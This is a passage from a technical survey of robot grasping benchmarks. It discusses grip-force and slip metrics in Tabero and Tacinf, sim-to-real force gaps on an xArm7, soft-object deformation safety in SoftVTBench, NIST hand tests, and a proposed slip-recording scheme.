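Neither of these tests recorded how hard the fingers pressed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, rebuilt LIBERO tasks in a simulator with touch-sensing fingertips and separated the finger forces into two parts. If $F_{L,z}$ and $F_{R,z}$ are the forces at right angles to the left and right fingertips, the grip force is

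$$F_{\text{grip}} = 2\min(|F_{L,z}|,\ |F_{R,z}|).$$

The applied force is the vector sum of the two fingertip forces with its sign reversed. It measures the net push or pull at the fingertips, including the object's weight. If the left finger presses with 12 newtons and the right with 10, the grip force is 20 newtons and the applied force across the grip is 2 newtons. Because the grip force counts both fingers, holding the 0.5-kilogram object requires a grip force of at least 9.8 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.5 and 19.6 newtons at 0.25.

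For each trial, the benchmark reports the mean of each of the two forces during contact and the mean of the highest 5% of its readings. At 20 readings a second, a 10-second trial has 200 readings, so the highest 5% are ten readings, covering half a second in total. If one of those ten were 100 newtons and the other nine were 20 newtons, the reported mean would be 28 newtons.

Waiting can also lower the grip peak, because the measure averages the highest 5% of readings over the whole trial. Suppose a robot squeezes with 60 newtons for half a second and 20 newtons for the rest of a 10-second trial. Its grip peak is 60 newtons. If the robot then waits 10 seconds with an empty hand, the highest 5% covers one second of readings, half at 60 newtons and half at 20, so the grip peak falls to 40 newtons.

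### How much grip a policy can give up

To create gentle and firm demonstrations, Wu and colleagues replayed existing LIBERO trajectories with different gripper stiffness and damping settings. The replayed motions completed an average of 60% of tasks with the default settings, 50% at a quarter of the default values, and 36% at a tenth. The decline varied by task suite. Across the same three settings, success was 84%, 87% and 73% in the suite that varies the objects, but 42%, 24% and 7% in the suite that varies their positions.

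The team then trained policies on nine pick-and-place tasks, with words such as "firmly" or "gently" in the instructions. The first two policies in the table received tactile signals and predicted a target force for a feedback controller to reach. The third had neither tactile input nor force targets and learned from plain open and close commands.

| Gentle training data | Instruction | Success | Mean grip | Highest 5% of grip |
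|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of default settings | Firm | 87% | 31.3 N | 61.3 N |
| | Gentle | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| 10% of default settings | Firm | 86% | 32.4 N | 62.7 N |
| | Gentle | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |
| 10%, open and close commands only | Firm | 86% | 35.8 N | 65.7 N |
| | Gentle | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |

The first policy cut its mean grip force by 73%, and its success rate fell by 8 percentage points. The second cut its grip force by 89%, and its success rate fell by 34 points. The third did not grip more gently when instructed to, but a leaderboard based on success alone would rank it first on gentle instructions.

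The formula for minimum grip helps explain the difference. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, a grip force of 8.5 newtons can hold up to about 430 grams, while 3.7 newtons can hold only about 190 grams, ignoring acceleration. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower success to difficulty keeping stable contact, but they don't count slips, so the 34-point difference could include other kinds of failure.

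For the second policy, gentle instructions reduced grip force much more than applied force. Compared with firm instructions, the highest 5% of grip forces fell by 82%, but the highest 5% of applied forces fell only from 6.9 to 5.1 newtons. A single "gentleness" score would hide this difference.

### Leaving out the moments of slip

*Tacinf*, which grew out of this work, averages grip force only over the intervals when the object is not sliding against the fingertips, to estimate the grip that held the object steady. Suppose a hand holds a box with 10 newtons for 4 seconds, then loosens to 4 newtons and lets the box slide for 1 second. The average grip force is 8.8 newtons over the whole contact but 10 newtons when the slip is excluded.

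The second number better describes the stable hold, but it leaves out the one second of weak grip that caused the slip. A benchmark that uses it should also report the time spent slipping. The benchmark should specify its slip detector too, which *Tacinf* does not do, because the detector determines which readings enter the average.

The published results don't show how much the refinement matters. *Tacinf* reprints the grip forces in the table above unchanged, although it defines both the average and the grip force differently. Its formula uses each finger's full force, including the sideways part, instead of only the force at right angles to the fingertip.

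The project then tested policies on a real xArm7 arm after training them on the tasks only in simulation. Each policy had 50 simulated and 20 real trials per object and instruction. The table gives the mean measured grip for the policy with the highest success rate on the real robot, 98.3%.

| Object | Simulated, firm | Simulated, gentle | Real, firm | Real, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitasoy carton | 25.3 N | 9.0 N | 19.7 N | 13.2 N |
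| Coca-Cola | 7.7 N | 4.5 N | 8.0 N | 6.4 N |
| Cookie | 24.5 N | 7.5 N | 6.9 N | 6.3 N |

The policy gripped every object harder under firm instructions than under gentle ones, both in simulation and on the robot, but the size of the difference was not the same in the two. For the cookie, the difference was 17 newtons in simulation and 0.6 newtons on the robot. Across the four policies with published force measurements, the average force of firm grips was 4.6 to 10.3 newtons higher in simulation than on the robot. For gentle grips, the average forces in simulation and on the robot differed by about 2 newtons or less.

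Success rates agreed much better between simulation and the real robot, with a correlation of 0.998 across eight policies, or 0.961 without the two that never succeeded. A simulator can therefore predict which policy will complete the task even if it doesn't predict the policy's grip force.

Some of the difference in force may come from the sensors, whose readings depend on where the object touches the pad. *Tacinf* treats the hardware values as useful only for relative trends. For these tests it also adds the two fingers' forces, because single-finger readings were inaccurate. Fingers pressing with 12 and 8 newtons then give a grip force of 20 newtons, whereas doubling the smaller force gives 16, so these values are not comparable with Tabero's.

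### Drops and deformation of soft objects

A benchmark can directly measure how much a soft object is crushed. *SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates baked goods and simple soft shapes with the finite element method, which divides an object into small connected pieces and computes how each one deforms. A robot with tactile fingertips must pick up an object and place it at a target. Matching tasks with rigid objects help distinguish poor handling of soft materials from a general inability to pick things up.

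Goal success requires only that the robot completes the task. Safety success also requires that the robot doesn't drop the object and the peak deformation stays below a limit set for that object. The policy doesn't receive the deformation data, so it has to estimate softness from images and touch.

Adding touch to a policy based on π0.5 raised safety success from 21.4% to 35.6% on the tasks that vary the soft object, while goal success stayed about the same. Ranking the policies by goal success would therefore not have shown most of the benefit of touch.

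Deformation measures crushing better than force does here, because 10 newtons can flatten a pastry but leave a firm sponge almost unchanged. It is less clear whether slip makes a trial unsafe, because Jing and colleagues define a safe trial in one place as having no drop and in another as having neither slip nor drop. A short slide that ends in a secure grip could therefore count as safe or unsafe.

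A later version, *SoftVTBench* (2026), combines task success and a deformation tolerance in a Deformation-aware Success Rate. As with LIBERO-Safety's combined rate, a reader can't tell whether the robot failed to finish the task or deformed the object too much unless the benchmark also reports deformation.

### NIST's grip and pull tests

All of these results depend on both the policy's choices and the gripper's physical limits. *Performance Metrics and Test Methods for Robotic Hands*, a NIST draft (Falco, Van Wyk and Messina, 2018), describes tests of the hand alone, independent of the arm and cameras.

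The grasp-strength test uses a cylinder split lengthwise, with force sensors inside to record how hard the hand squeezes. Since a hand may be stronger in one direction, the test turns the cylinder between 0 and 90 degrees. The recordings separate the initial peak as the hand closes from the steadier force that follows.

In the slip resistance test, the hand wraps around a plastic pipe at maximum power, and a motor pulls the pipe along its axis with a cable. A spring in the line makes the load build slowly. A sensor records the force until the pipe visibly slips, and the highest force is the slip resistance. The researchers used pipes with inner diameters from 2.5 to 10 centimetres.

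These tests measure what a hand can hold under a set load. Because the hand always squeezes as hard as it can, they don't measure whether a policy would grip a paper cup with suitable force, and a hand can score well even if the policy controlling it constantly drops things.

A similar pull test could still help explain a policy's slips. If a two-finger gripper presses with 30 newtons per finger and an object starts to slide at a pull of 30 newtons, the friction coefficient is 0.5. The benchmark can then calculate the minimum grip force for that object and check whether the policy used too little force or the gripper could not have supplied enough.

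### A slip record for both platforms

Relative motion is the most consistent basis for a slip record, because it has the same meaning in a simulator and on a real robot. Let $\mathbf{x}(t)$ be the object's position measured from the hand and turning with it, and let $t_0$ be the moment when the grip has settled. The slip distance is

$$s(t) = |\mathbf{x}(t) - \mathbf{x}(t_0)|.$$

A benchmark could count a slip when this distance exceeds 5 millimetres, and end it when the object moves less than 1 millimetre in half a second. The object's new position becomes the starting point for the next slip. These values are illustrative, but any benchmark has to state its own, because a rule that ends slips later could count two slides as one. Intended releases and turns don't count as slips, and rotation needs its own limit in degrees.

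Each trial has a count of slips, and each slip has a distance, a duration and an outcome. The outcome is "caught" if the object is still in the grip when it stops sliding.

| Invented trial | Slips | Distance | Duration | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle jerks downwards in the fingers | 1 | 30 mm | 0.2 s | Yes |
| Heavy pan creeps through the grip | 1 | 30 mm | 5 s | Yes |
| Butter falls into the box too early | 1 | 15 mm before it leaves the fingers | 0.1 s | No |

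The count is the same for all three, and only the duration distinguishes the bottle from the pan. The butter was not caught, even though it landed in the right place and the task succeeded.

A simulator can supply every entry in the slip record from stored positions. A real robot needs a camera or markers to track the object relative to the hand, and tracking at 20 images a second can time a slip only to within about 50 milliseconds. A person watching ordinary video can still count slips and record whether the robot caught the object, provided the minimum slip distance is large enough to see, such as 1 centimetre. The simulated record should then use the same minimum. For a soft object, the tracked point should be close to the fingers, because squeezing can move the object's centre without any slip.

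The slip count should be reported with the number of lifts, for the same reason that ManiGuard needed a violation rate for trials with contact. In the small-arm pilot, the slip rate is 15% of all trials but 21% of lifts.
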